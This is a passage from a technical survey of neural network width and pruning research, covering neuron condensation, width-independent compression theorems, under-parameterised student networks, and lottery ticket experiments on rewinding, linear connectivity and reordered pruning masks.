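These traps are probably less common in larger networks. With one input and no bias, H is a single number, so unless it is zero, some values of λ always give a minimum. With two inputs, Fukumizu and Amari often found that the inner Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues, which makes every split a saddle. They add that if a network has several outputs, every point on the line is a saddle. However, *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) proves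 that if a nonlinearity is flat on some interval, as ReLU is for negative inputs, local minima of narrow networks with one hidden layer can remain local minima in wider ones. The inputs to the extra neurons can fall in the flat region, where small weight changes don't affect the neurons' output.

When a wide network is trained from scratch, training therefore slows down at a narrow network's solution more often than it ends there.

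### Wide networks that condense

Splitting also works in reverse. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, merging them and adding their outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. For ReLU neurons, the incoming weights only have to point in the same direction. For example, 2·relu(x) + relu(3x) = 5·relu(x), so neurons with incoming and outgoing weights (1, 2) and (3, 1) merge into one with weights (1, 5).

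Training often produces such a situation by itself. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes how neurons in a layer gather into groups with similar outputs, which it calls condensation. Small initial weights encourage condensation, as does dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training. The number of groups typically grows during training, so a wide network can behave like a very narrow one at first and gradually like wider ones. This fits the embedding principle, since a fully condensed network computes the same function as a narrower one and may pass close to that network's stationary points.

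*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) tracks how neurons condense in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons and four training examples. The training loss fell quickly, while the neurons still pointed in many directions. The range of directions then began to narrow. Once the neurons' sizes had nearly settled, they closed in on two directions, and the angles within each group shrank roughly exponentially. The test loss also fell late, as the learned function approached the target. Two networks with the same low training loss can therefore differ greatly in how far their width can be reduced, depending on when training stopped.

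*Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) shrinks trained networks by merging neurons that point in nearly the same direction. Merging kept the accuracy of a network for simulating combustion and also worked on convolutional image classifiers. When two neurons point in exactly the same direction, merging them leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In practice, the directions agree only approximately, so merging introduces some error.

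*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) looked for two looser kinds of surplus neurons in larger networks. It called neurons prunable if removing them hardly changed the network's answers, and redundant if their activations were nearly weighted sums of other neurons' activations. A neuron can be redundant without being prunable. For example, splitting a neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2 into two copies with outgoing weights 1001 and −999 preserves the function, but deleting the first copy leaves −999·relu(x) in place of 2·relu(x). Removing a redundant neuron safely requires recomputing the outgoing weights of the neurons that stay.

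Casper and colleagues trained several image classifiers and some small fully connected networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They counted prunable neurons by removing neurons at random until 20% of the test labels changed, and redundant neurons by measuring how many directions explained 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. In all but two of their comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of surplus neurons. Changing the size of the initial weights shifted the balance between prunable and redundant neurons.

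The number of neurons that were not surplus also grew with width, though more slowly, so these results don't mean that a wide network is just a narrow one with surplus neurons added. Allowing 20% of the labels to change is also a lenient threshold. Surplus neurons appeared even in networks that had memorised random labels, so their presence doesn't show that a network has found the simple solution a narrow one would learn.

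### Keeping a limited number of neurons

A wide layer can be made narrower even if no two of its neurons are alike. Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that, under certain conditions, a deep network can be closely approximated by one of the same depth whose width depends on the number of inputs and the accepted error, but not on the original width.

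The argument treats each neuron's activation as a function of the network's input x, which may have few entries even if the layer has thousands of neurons. Near x = 0, the value of a smooth function and its derivatives up to order k determine it up to a small error. With d inputs, there are C(d+k, d) of these numbers. For example, a function of two inputs has one value, two first derivatives and three second derivatives, so for k = 2 there are C(4, 2) = 6. The method compresses a layer in three steps:

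1. For each neuron, list the value and derivatives at x = 0 up to order k.
2. Choose neurons whose lists can produce all the others as weighted sums. Linear algebra guarantees that C(d+k, d) neurons are enough, because that is the length of each list.
3. Delete the other neurons and recompute the outgoing weights of those that remain, so that the layer's total contribution has the same value and derivatives as before.

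Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer has one input and an exponential nonlinearity. Three neurons with outgoing weights of 1 give e^(0.1x) + e^(0.2x) + e^(0.3x), which has a value of 3 and a slope of 0.6 at x = 0. For k = 1, two neurons are enough to match both. If we keep the first and third, their outgoing weights p and q must satisfy p + q = 3 and 0.1p + 0.3q = 0.6, so both are 1.5. At x = 1, the original layer gives 3.676 and the compressed one gives 3.683. At x = 3, they give 5.63 and 5.71, so the error grows with distance from x = 0, where the derivatives match.

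In general, the error shrinks roughly as (R/ρ)^(k+1), where R is the largest size of the inputs and ρ is the distance over which the network's functions stay well behaved when extended to complex numbers. If R is half of ρ, raising k by one about halves the error. A small error therefore needs only a moderate k, but the number of neurons grows as (log(1/error))^d, which can become very large when there are many inputs.

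| Inputs d | Order k | Neurons that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 66 |
| 10 | 5 | 3,003 |
| 50 | 5 | 3,478,761 |
| 784 | 1 | 785 |
| 784 | 2 | 308,505 |

The first entry is C(12, 2) = 12·11/2 = 66. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so matching second derivatives takes up to C(786, 784) = 786·785/2 = 308,505 neurons. At that size, the theorem is not useful for a layer of ordinary width. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that common image datasets vary along only about 10 to 50 dimensions. Using this lower dimension in the formula would reduce the number of neurons, but the theorem permits that only if the inputs lie exactly on a smooth surface of that dimension and meet some further conditions. It is an open problem whether the theorem extends to inputs that are only close to such a surface.

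The nonlinearity must also be analytic, meaning that its derivatives at a point determine it nearby. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not. The theorem applies to one fixed parent at a time. Its constants depend on the size of the parent's weights, so it doesn't imply that parents of width 1,000 and 1,000,000 trained on the same task can shrink to the same width.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on networks with two inputs. In networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, they reduced every hidden layer to 66 neurons. The output hardly changed for inputs of size up to 1, with errors below one ten-millionth when the nonlinearity was GELU. They also trained five sigmoid networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons to compute a smooth function of two inputs. In the median case, 28 neurons per layer kept the error on the task within 5% of the original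 network's without further training, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 304. All five networks violated the theorem's condition on input size, so the method can work beyond what the proof covers.

These compressed networks keep many of the parent's features but few of its weight values. One layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so compressing every hidden layer recomputes every weight matrix except the first, where the remaining neurons keep their original incoming weights. In later layers, the remaining neurons still respond to inputs almost as before, but through new weights.

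The theorem also starts from an already trained wide network. It shows that some narrow network computes nearly the same function, but not that gradient training from random weights would find it.

### Shrinking a network before training

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) go further on training in an earlier paper, *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*. They aim to shrink a wide network before training so that it learns just as the original would have. They call this the dynamical lottery ticket hypothesis, after an older conjecture that large networks contain small subnetworks that train equally well on their own.

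Wang and colleagues' argument uses permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons before training only reorders them afterwards, so the trained network's output depends on the neurons' initial weights but not on the neurons' order. If this dependence is smooth enough, the output depends mostly on the moments of those weights, such as their means, variances, correlations and higher-order averages. Wang and colleagues select a small number of the initial neurons and give each a multiplicity c, chosen so that the weighted moments match those of the full set. A neuron with c = 5 stands for five neurons of the original network, so its contribution to the output is multiplied by five.

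The training rule must also change. The gradient of a neuron with c = 5 is five times that of a single neuron, so the new rule divides it by 5. The neuron then moves as each of the five neurons it represents would have moved.

For a layer of width N whose neurons have m weights each, Wang and colleagues prove that a number of neurons growing only as the m-th power of log(N/ε) can reproduce the trained network's predictions to within ε. The proof assumes that these predictions, as a function of the initial weights, have a well-behaved Taylor series. They acknowledge that this isn't clear in theory, even when the untrained network meets the condition, but they expect it to hold for a limited number of smooth training steps. They also leave open how far one could shrink each layer of a deep network. Their 2026 paper covers deep networks, but its method preserves only the function a network computes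 after training, and they state explicitly that the paper does not establish the dynamical hypothesis.

In one experiment, a ReLU network with one hidden layer was reduced from 10,000 neurons to 1,000 before being trained on a function of two inputs. Under three training rules, the reduced network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of the wide network throughout training. ReLU doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness condition, so here too the method worked in a case the theorem doesn't cover.

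An ordinary narrow network differs from the one in the theorem because its neurons are a fresh random sample, not a selection that matches the moments of a particular wide network, and they all count equally. In the mean-field picture, the output error from a random sample of n neurons shrinks only as 1/√n, whereas a matched selection can do much better. The theorem therefore shows that some narrow networks can follow a wide one through training, but not that a typical one does.

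### Students with too few neurons

When a network is too small to reproduce a larger one, its neurons could each copy one of the larger network's neurons or stand in for several. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, studied this choice in a case that allows exact answers. The teacher has one hidden layer of k neurons:

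f*(x) = σ(v₁·x) + … + σ(vₖ·x)

The teacher's incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and its outgoing weights are all 1. The nonlinearity is the error function, erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, there are no biases, and the loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs. The student has the same form but only n neurons, where n is less than k, and its weights can take any values.

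If the student has a single neuron, its best incoming weights point in the average direction of the teacher's, with length 1/√(2k−1). Its best outgoing weight is k. The loss is then

L(k) = (2/π)·(k·arcsin(1/2) − k²·arcsin(1/(2k)))

For larger students, Şimşek and colleagues consider copy-average solutions, in which each student neuron approximates the sum of a separate group of teacher neurons as well as a single neuron can. If the group has only one teacher neuron, the student neuron copies it. They prove that all such solutions are stationary points. In the best one for a student with n neurons, n−1 neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the last averages the rest.

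With k = 4 and n = 3, two student neurons copy v₁ and v₂. The third has an incoming weight vector of length 1/√3, or 0.58, that points halfway between v₃ and v₄, and an outgoing weight of 2. The loss is L(2) = 0.023. Deleting one teacher neuron and keeping the other three unchanged would give a loss equal to the average square of one neuron's output. That is 1/3, about 14 times as high.

Recomputing the outgoing weights after the deletion would not help. On these inputs, the outputs of different teacher neurons are independent and average zero, so the three remaining neurons contain no information about the missing one. The student can improve only by changing its incoming weights. But three exact copies also form a stationary point, so gradient descent started exactly there would not move. In practice, noise from small batches would push the weights away from it.

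For n = 2, the theorem implies that one copy and one average of three neurons, with a loss of L(3) = 0.041, is better than two averages of two neurons each, with a loss of 2·L(2) = 0.046. Averaging many neurons adds so little loss because the error function is close to a straight line for most of these inputs. A linear function accounts for about 95% of the mean square of a teacher neuron's output. The sum of several linear functions is also linear, and a neuron with small incoming weights is nearly linear, so it can approximate their sum. The loss can be much higher for other nonlinearities. For a student with one ReLU neuron, it grows as the square of the number of teacher neurons, while for the error function it grows almost in proportion to that number.

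The theorem doesn't show that the best copy-average solution has the lowest loss of all possible weight settings. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture this for students that are small enough relative to their teachers. To find out where training leads, they simulated gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from 20 random starts for each pair of sizes. For students with 8, 12 or 16 neurons, the outcome depended on the ratio n/k:

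| Student's share of the teacher's neurons | Where gradient flow ended |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | The best copy-average solution, from every start |
| About 0.46 to 0.6 | Either that solution or one in which every student neuron approximately copies a different teacher neuron |
| Above about 0.6 | Approximate copies only, from every start |

When the ratio of student neurons to teacher neurons was between about 0.6 and 0.75, training therefore consistently missed the copy-average solution, even though it has a lower loss than the approximate copies. Above about 0.75, the approximate copies have the lower loss. These thresholds don't apply to very small networks. A student with two neurons and a teacher with three, a ratio of 0.67, still reached the copy-average solution.

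According to these figures, a student with 8 neurons and a teacher with 20 would end up with seven exact copies and one neuron that averages the other 13. After alignment, seven of the student's neurons would match neurons in the teacher, while the eighth would match none of them. Its loss would be 0.19, compared with 4 for eight exact copies. A researcher who examined only the student could easily mistake the averaging neuron for a feature of the teacher. (This differs from superposition, which keeps features separable.)

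Şimşek and colleagues suggest using these solutions as starting points for distillation. A student nearly as wide as its teacher would start with only copies, while a much narrower one would start with n−1 copies and an average. They don't know whether this would work for teachers whose neurons overlap or differ in importance, or for inputs with correlated entries, which are typical of real data. With ReLU, the copy-average solutions are not exact stationary points, but gradient flow ended near them in several experiments.

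## Whether a lottery ticket returns to the pruned solution

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can train just as well on its own. Frankle and Carbin called this subnetwork a winning ticket because they thought it succeeded through a lucky draw of initial weights. If luck were the only reason, a small network trained from scratch might sometimes be equally lucky. Later experiments suggest instead that a ticket succeeds because its mask (the choice of which weights to keep) and its early weights lead training back towards a solution that the large network had already found.

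### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin found their tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Fill a dense network with random weights W₀ and train it to the end.
2. Set the smallest remaining weights to zero, typically 20% of them, and record the survivors in a mask m.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in W₀, which gives the sparse starting point m ⊙ W₀.
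4. Train this sparse network with the mask fixed, then return to step 2 until few enough weights remain.

The mask depends only on the weights after training. Suppose four weights start at 0.3, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, and training changes them to 0.9, −0.1, −0.7 and 1.1. Pruning the weight with the smallest magnitude removes the second one, even though it had the second-largest magnitude at the start. The ticket then starts from 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0.8.

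According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, if a dense network with random initial weights W₀ reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) at step j, with test accuracy a, then there is a mask m that keeps only a small fraction of the weights and lets the network starting from m ⊙ W₀ reach its lowest validation loss at step j′ ≤ j, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a. A winning ticket must therefore be at least as accurate as the full network and train in no more steps.

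The clearest support came from a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and about 266,000 weights. With 21% of the weights left, tickets reached their lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Their accuracy fell below the full network's only when 2.9% of the weights, or about 7,700, remained. When Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the full network's with 21.1% of the weights left, so the masks alone could not explain the tickets' success. In two of their convolutional networks, however, moderately sparse masks helped somewhat even with new starting weights.

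"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" also includes a bolder conjecture, labelled untested, that gradient training of a dense network might work by finding a well-initialised subset of the weights and training that. Dense networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets. The paper's experiment can't confirm this, since it identifies the subset only after the dense network has been trained.

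### Why larger networks needed rewinding

The procedure failed on larger image classifiers trained with standard learning rates. The table gives accuracies in per cent from the 2020 study by Frankle and colleagues. Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

| Network and data | Weights kept | Full network | Ticket reset to step 0 | Same mask, new random weights |
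|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| VGG-16 with warm-up, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 |

Without warm-up, the original starting weights of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were no better than new random ones. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) solved this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* by rewinding, which means resetting the surviving weights to their values at an early step of the parent's training instead of step 0. For ResNet-20 (which the paper calls ResNet-18), step 500 of 30,000 was late enough. With rewinding, a ResNet-50 that kept 11% of its weights lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet.

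To see why rewinding helped, they compared the final weights of a ticket trained alone with the values the same weights had after training the full network and applying the mask. Both runs saw the same examples in the same order from the rewinding step onwards. When ResNet-20's ticket started from step 0, the changes in its weights were orthogonal to those in the full network, and the final weights were as far from their full-network values as they were under a mask with its entries shuffled within each layer. When the ticket started from step 500, its weights ended up much closer to their full-network values, but weights under shuffled masks did not.

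Even weights with the same starting values and training data can end up unrelated if the rest of the network is present in one training run and absent in the other. On MNIST, where tickets work from step 0, the tickets' final weights were closer to the full network's than the final weights of networks with shuffled masks were, at every rewinding step.

The 2020 study also tested a related property, stability to data order. As with full networks, it trained two copies of each ticket with the examples in different orders and counted the ticket as stable if the copies ended up linearly connected. In the table above, the stable tickets were exactly those that matched the full network.

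Rewinding made the unstable tickets stable, and their accuracy matched the full network's from about the same rewinding step. For ResNet-20 this was step 500, while the unpruned network became stable at about step 2,000. For ResNet-50 it was the fifth pass through the data, compared with the eighteenth for the unpruned network. In ResNet-20, stability and full accuracy arrived together only when between 13% and 51% of the weights remained. When more than 80% remained, even random masks gave full accuracy, and below 13% the tickets did not reach it at any rewinding step that Frankle and colleagues tried.

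These experiments show a correlation, but Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, changed stability another way. They used larger batches, which average out much of the randomness in each training step. With batches of 128 images, ResNet-20 tickets reset to step 0 were no better than networks with new random weights. With batches of 1,024 or more, they were clearly better, even without rewinding. The earlier failures therefore depended on how the networks were trained and did not show that their initial weights lacked tickets.

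### Tickets compared with the pruned solution

A stable ticket reaches much the same solution whenever it trains. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) investigated which solution that is. They gradually removed weights from a network as it trained, and called the resulting trained sparse network the pruned solution. They then applied its mask to the dense network's early weights, to make a ticket, and to new random weights. Since all these networks have nonzero weights in the same positions, the weights of one network can be subtracted directly from those of another.

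They did this for two networks. They pruned LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, to 5% of its weights and reset those weights to their values at step 0. They pruned ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, to 20% of its weights and rewound those to step 2,000 or 5,000 (the paper gives both figures). The table shows averages over five runs.

| Measure | LeNet-5 ticket | LeNet-5, new random weights | ResNet-50 ticket | ResNet-50, new random weights |
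|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from pruned solution before training | 13.6 | 17.5 | 147 | 200 |
| Distance from pruned solution after training | 8.0 | 25.6 | 39 | 216 |
| Predictions that differ from the pruned solution's | 0.9% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 97.2% | 75.7% | 71.2% |

Training moved the tickets towards the pruned solution and the other networks away from it. The tickets were also linearly connected to the pruned solution, while a loss barrier separated it from the networks with new random weights. Early in training, the tickets' gradients were as weak as those of other sparse networks, so the tickets didn't start with an advantage there. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution.

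Equal accuracy alone does not explain this agreement. Evci and colleagues made other pruned ResNet-50 networks from different random weights, and these were as accurate as the tickets but differed from the original pruned solution on 16.2% of images. On MNIST, the ticket's predictions differed from the pruned solution's on 0.9% of images, and restarting training from the pruned solution itself changed almost as many (0.8%). A shared starting point does not explain the agreement either. Five LeNet-5 runs with the same mask and new random weights, identical across runs, disagreed with each other on 3.2% of images on average, compared with 0.4% for five runs of one ticket.

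Adnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 for sparse versions of ResNet-20 with 10% of the weights. Several runs of one ticket gave different predictions for 3.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9.3% for networks pruned from separate random weights. For a version four times as wide on CIFAR-100, the figures were 11.7% and 25.9%.

As a result, combining tickets helps little. An ensemble of five tickets raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.2% to 91.4%, whereas an ensemble of separately pruned networks raised it from 91.1% to 93.3%.

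A ticket can relearn a solution without recovering its exact weights. After training, the ResNet-50 tickets were still about a quarter as far from the pruned solution as they were at initialization, and the LeNet-5 tickets more than half as far. Evci and colleagues measured distances without reordering neurons, so the large distances for the other networks may partly reflect neurons in different positions. But those networks' predictions also differed more from the pruned solution's than the tickets' predictions did, and neuron order can't explain that.

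### The same region but not always the same basin

Evci and colleagues tested one level of sparsity per network. Maene and colleagues pruned ResNet-20 over 25 rounds and compared the trained networks across rounds. They measured the angle between two networks, using only the weights that remained in both, and scaled it so that 0 means the same direction and 1 means orthogonal. Two unrelated networks score close to 1, because random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

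With batches of 128, where the tickets failed, the final weights from each round were almost orthogonal to those from the other rounds, although every round reset the surviving weights to the same initial values. With batches of 1,024 or 2,048, where the tickets worked, training returned to similar weights each round. The angles between them were very small, especially when a medium share of the weights remained.

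The returning might still be a side effect of stable training and not the reason for the tickets' success. To test this, Maene and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that pushes a ticket away from all earlier solutions:

penalty = (λ/R) · Σᵣ cos²(θ, θᵣ)

Here θ is the current weight vector, θᵣ is the solution from an earlier round r, R is the number of earlier solutions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The calculation uses only the weights that the current mask keeps. Each term is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. Penalising only the most recent solution didn't work, because the network returned to the one before it.

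With the full penalty, tickets did no better than networks with new random weights. The penalty had no noticeable effect on those networks, but they ended up nearly orthogonal to the earlier solutions anyway, so it had little to change. A ticket has to move a long way to satisfy the penalty, and that disruption may have lowered its accuracy.

Maene and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by giving λ a negative sign, so that the extra term attracted networks to earlier solutions. Tickets then also worked with small batches, though not as well as with rewinding. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that returning to an earlier solution helps a ticket succeed.

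Maene and colleagues disagree in part with Evci and colleagues about whether tickets return to the same basin, a region of weight space where straight lines between solutions have no barrier. Even with batches of 2,048, Maene and colleagues found barriers between solutions from successive rounds when most of the weights remained and when very few did, so tickets returned to the same basin only at medium sparsities. The angles between solutions were still much smaller than for networks with new random weights, which suggests that tickets returned to the same general region at all these sparsities.

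### From one round of pruning to the next

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared networks from different pruning rounds in more detail. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their values at an early training step. They counted two networks as linearly connected if test error on the straight line between their weights rose by less than the ordinary variation between training runs. Once the networks were fairly sparse, those from two successive rounds were linearly connected if and only if both matched the dense network's accuracy. When the weights were reset to step 0 or a very early step, the networks were not connected and did not match that accuracy.

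In the first few rounds, removing the smallest weights barely raised the error, so the network was still in the low-error region before retraining. In later rounds, the removal pushed the network out of this region, but retraining from the rewound weights brought it back. Tickets lost accuracy at the same sparsity at which retraining stopped returning them to this region.

The early weights partly explain this ability to return. Paul and colleagues took the rewound weights of one round and changed them in a random direction, by as much as the next mask would have changed them. Wherever pruning produced accurate networks, training from the altered weights still ended in the same linearly connected region. The mask also matters, because applying random masks to the same early weights doesn't produce accurate sparse networks. The mask has to keep a set of weights that can still form a good solution.

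This requirement also limits how many weights one can remove at once. Paul and colleagues approximate the loss around a trained network by a quadratic bowl and treat the remaining weights as a random subspace. Removing a fraction f of D weights then leaves a good solution within reach only if

f < (1/D) · Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

where R is now the distance that the removal moves the weights, and rᵢ is how far one can go along direction i of the bowl before the loss becomes too high. Suppose rᵢ is 3R in half of the directions and R/3 in the rest. These directions contribute 0.9 and 0.1 each, so the limit is 50%. If only one direction in ten is that flat, the limit drops to 18%, which rules out the usual 20%.

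In measurements, the bowl got steeper as networks became sparser, and the formula predicted fairly well the point at which removing random weights would fail. Removing the smallest weights worked slightly better than predicted because these weights tend to lie along flatter directions.

Two successive networks can be linearly connected even though their weights have changed considerably. Each round deletes the smallest 20% of the weights, but Paul and colleagues found many small weights again after retraining, so some of the surviving weights must have shrunk relative to the average. Maene and colleagues saw few weights near zero in their stable runs, because the surviving weights stayed close to their earlier, larger values. How closely a ticket's individual weights return to their earlier values therefore seems to depend on the training settings.

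Small changes can also add up over many rounds. On ImageNet, every successive pair of accurate networks was connected, but there was a barrier between the earliest and the sparsest. The effect was even more extreme in the CIFAR-100 networks.

### Whether the ticket is connected to the dense parent

The pruned solution in Evci and colleagues' experiments was already sparse, so its link to the ticket doesn't show how either relates to the dense parent. Paul and colleagues also tested the dense network and found a small barrier between it and the sparse networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but none on CIFAR-10.

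Their explanation is that sparse networks become stable earlier in training than dense ones. At a rewinding step that suits the tickets, the dense network may not have settled into a basin yet, so even two dense runs from that step can end up with a barrier between them. The CIFAR-10 exception fits this explanation, because Paul and colleagues rewound to step 2,000, about when the unpruned ResNet-20 became stable in Frankle and colleagues' experiments. The barrier also shrank when they rewound to later steps. The first sparse network doesn't need to return to the dense solution anyway, because with 80% of the weights left there are many other good solutions.

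Adnan and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that the ticket and the dense network lie in the same basin. They measured the barrier between the dense network and the sparse network after each round of pruning, until 10% of the weights remained. The barrier stayed low throughout after they applied REPAIR, which corrects the shrunken activations of averaged networks. They say Paul and colleagues missed the shared basin because they didn't make this correction.

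Paul and colleagues measured the barrier on the straight line between the weights, while Adnan and colleagues first used REPAIR to restore the normal spread of activations in the networks along that line. Both results can be correct, because a small barrier can disappear after this adjustment. If so, the barrier came from averaging the weights and is poor evidence that the ticket had found a different solution. But, as with other networks, a low barrier after REPAIR is weaker evidence of close weights than a low barrier without it.

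The masks also differed. Paul and colleagues rewound the weights after every round. Adnan and colleagues found their mask by fine-tuning, continuing from the trained weights at a low learning rate after each removal. Because the weights never return to an early state while the mask is being chosen, such a mask may suit the dense solution particularly well. Adnan and colleagues also mapped the error around a dense network and its ticket using a widened ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Paul and colleagues had found no barrier even without the correction.

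In weight space, tickets therefore probably stay near the dense networks they came from, but it is less certain that both have the same solution. Comparing their predictions on individual images would test this better than measuring the height of the barrier between them.

### What a ticket implies about training from scratch

A ticket reset to step 0 starts with random weights, like a small network trained from scratch, but the mask that selects those weights comes from the end of the parent's training. In Evci and colleagues' LeNet-5 experiment, this selection alone put the ticket closer to the pruned solution before training than new random weights were (a distance of 13.6 against 17.5).

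A mask can also hold a lot of information. Specifying which 7,700 of 266,000 weights to keep takes about 50,000 bits, or 6.5 bits for each weight kept. With rewinding, a ticket also starts from weight values that depend partly on training the whole dense network.

The similarity between a ticket and its parent is therefore no evidence that small networks find the same solutions independently. The closest these experiments come to testing that is training networks with the parent's mask and new random weights. Those networks ended far from the pruned solution, with a barrier in between, and the ResNet-50 versions disagreed with it on more images than separately pruned networks did. Some of that disagreement must come from their lower accuracy, because a network with 71.2% accuracy must differ from one with 75.6% on at least 4.4% of images.

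A ticket is also a poor model of a narrow network. The MNIST ticket's 7,700 weights can be spread over as many as 300 neurons in the first layer, while a dense network with 784 inputs and the same number of weights can have fewer than ten neurons there.

Lottery tickets do not establish Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that large networks succeed by training a lucky subset of their weights. On MNIST, a ticket's weights changed in similar ways inside and outside the full network, which is compatible with the conjecture but equally compatible with the ticket relearning what the full network had found. For ResNet-20 at step 0, the same weights changed in unrelated ways inside and outside the full network, so how they changed in the full network depended on the other weights. This also weakens the suggestion by Morcos and colleagues that wide networks resemble each other because they are more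 likely to contain the same well-initialised subnetwork.

Lottery tickets show that a sparse network can have enough weights for a good solution and still fail to reach it from new random weights. On MNIST, networks pruned to between 21% and 3% of their weights reached full accuracy when trained from their original starting weights, but not from new ones. At those sizes, the number and arrangement of the connections were sufficient, and the difference in accuracy came from the starting weights.

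## Using a pruning mask with new random weights

Winning tickets often lose accuracy when researchers replace their early weights with new random ones, which suggests that the mask is specific to the run that produced it. The mask could also reflect something any network needs for the task, but with its entries arranged in one network's neuron order. If so, it should work in another network once its entries are reordered to match that network's neurons.

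### Fitting a mask to another network's neurons

For example, a layer might have two positive inputs and two ReLU neurons. In trained network A, the first neuron relies on the first input and the second neuron on the second, so pruning half the weights gives a mask with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Network B starts from different random weights and learns the same two neurons in the opposite order. Early in training, its neurons have incoming weights (−0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.1). A's mask keeps −0.2 and −0.1, so both neurons output zero for all inputs, their gradients are zero, and they can't learn. Swapping the rows of the mask keeps 0.5 and 0.6, the weights B would have relied on without pruning.

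In a deep network, reordering a mask works like reordering weights: the mask mₗ of layer l becomes πₗ·mₗ·πₗ₋₁ᵀ. Adnan and colleagues tested whether this makes masks reusable:

1. Train two dense networks, A and B, to the end from different random weights.
2. Prune A in rounds to get its mask.
3. Match A's neurons to B's by their activations and reorder the mask accordingly.
4. Return B to its weights after k passes through the data, apply the reordered mask, and train the sparse network.

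For comparison, they trained B's early weights under A's unaltered mask. B's neuron order is unrelated to A's, so this effectively pairs their neurons at random. They also trained the original ticket, which is A's early weights under A's mask.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for k = 25, out of 200 passes. Each cell lists the accuracies for the original ticket, the reordered mask and the unaltered mask, in that order.

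| Width of ResNet-20 | 80% of weights removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 97% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 92.3 / 90.7 / 90.4 | 91.4 / 90.0 / 88.8 | 90.4 / 88.2 / 87.0 | 89.3 / 86.2 / 85.7 |
| 4× | 95.7 / 95.3 / 94.8 | 95.6 / 94.9 / 94.2 | 95.3 / 94.5 / 93.7 | 94.9 / 94.1 / 92.7 |
| 8× | 96.1 / 95.9 / 95.6 | 96.0 / 95.8 / 95.2 | 95.9 / 95.6 / 94.9 | 95.9 / 95.2 / 94.5 |
| 16× | 96.1 / 96.0 / 95.7 | 96.2 / 96.1 / 95.7 | 96.1 / 96.1 / 95.6 | 96.1 / 95.9 / 95.3 |

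The reordered mask did better than the unaltered one in every cell, although with 80% of the weights removed its advantage was not much larger than the variation between runs. With 90% removed, reordering recovered about 45% of the accuracy gap between the unaltered mask and the ticket at standard width, and about 85% at 16 times that width. Adnan and colleagues attribute the improvement with width to better matching, since the barrier between the two aligned dense networks also shrank as width increased. Reordering recovered less of the gap on CIFAR-100, which is harder. With 97% of the weights removed, the widest network reached 81.1% accuracy as a ticket, 79.3% with the reordered mask and 77.2% with the unaltered one.

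In very wide networks, a low barrier can arise even when the neurons don't match. The mask results are better evidence of a real match, because a reordering that paired unrelated neurons should produce a mask no better than the unaltered one. The effect of later rewinding also supports a real match, since the unaltered mask suited B less well once B had settled further into its own solution. In the network four times the standard width, with 97% of the weights removed, raising k from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy under the unaltered mask from 92.9% to 91.9%, while accuracy under the reordered mask rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.1%.

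### What the method requires

Reordering hardly helped when B started from truly random weights. At k = 0, with standard width and 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 88.6% with the reordered mask and 88.5% with the unaltered one. The original ticket reached only 89.5%, compared with 92.8% for the dense network. Both tickets and reordered masks needed weights from a dense network that had already trained for a while to work well.

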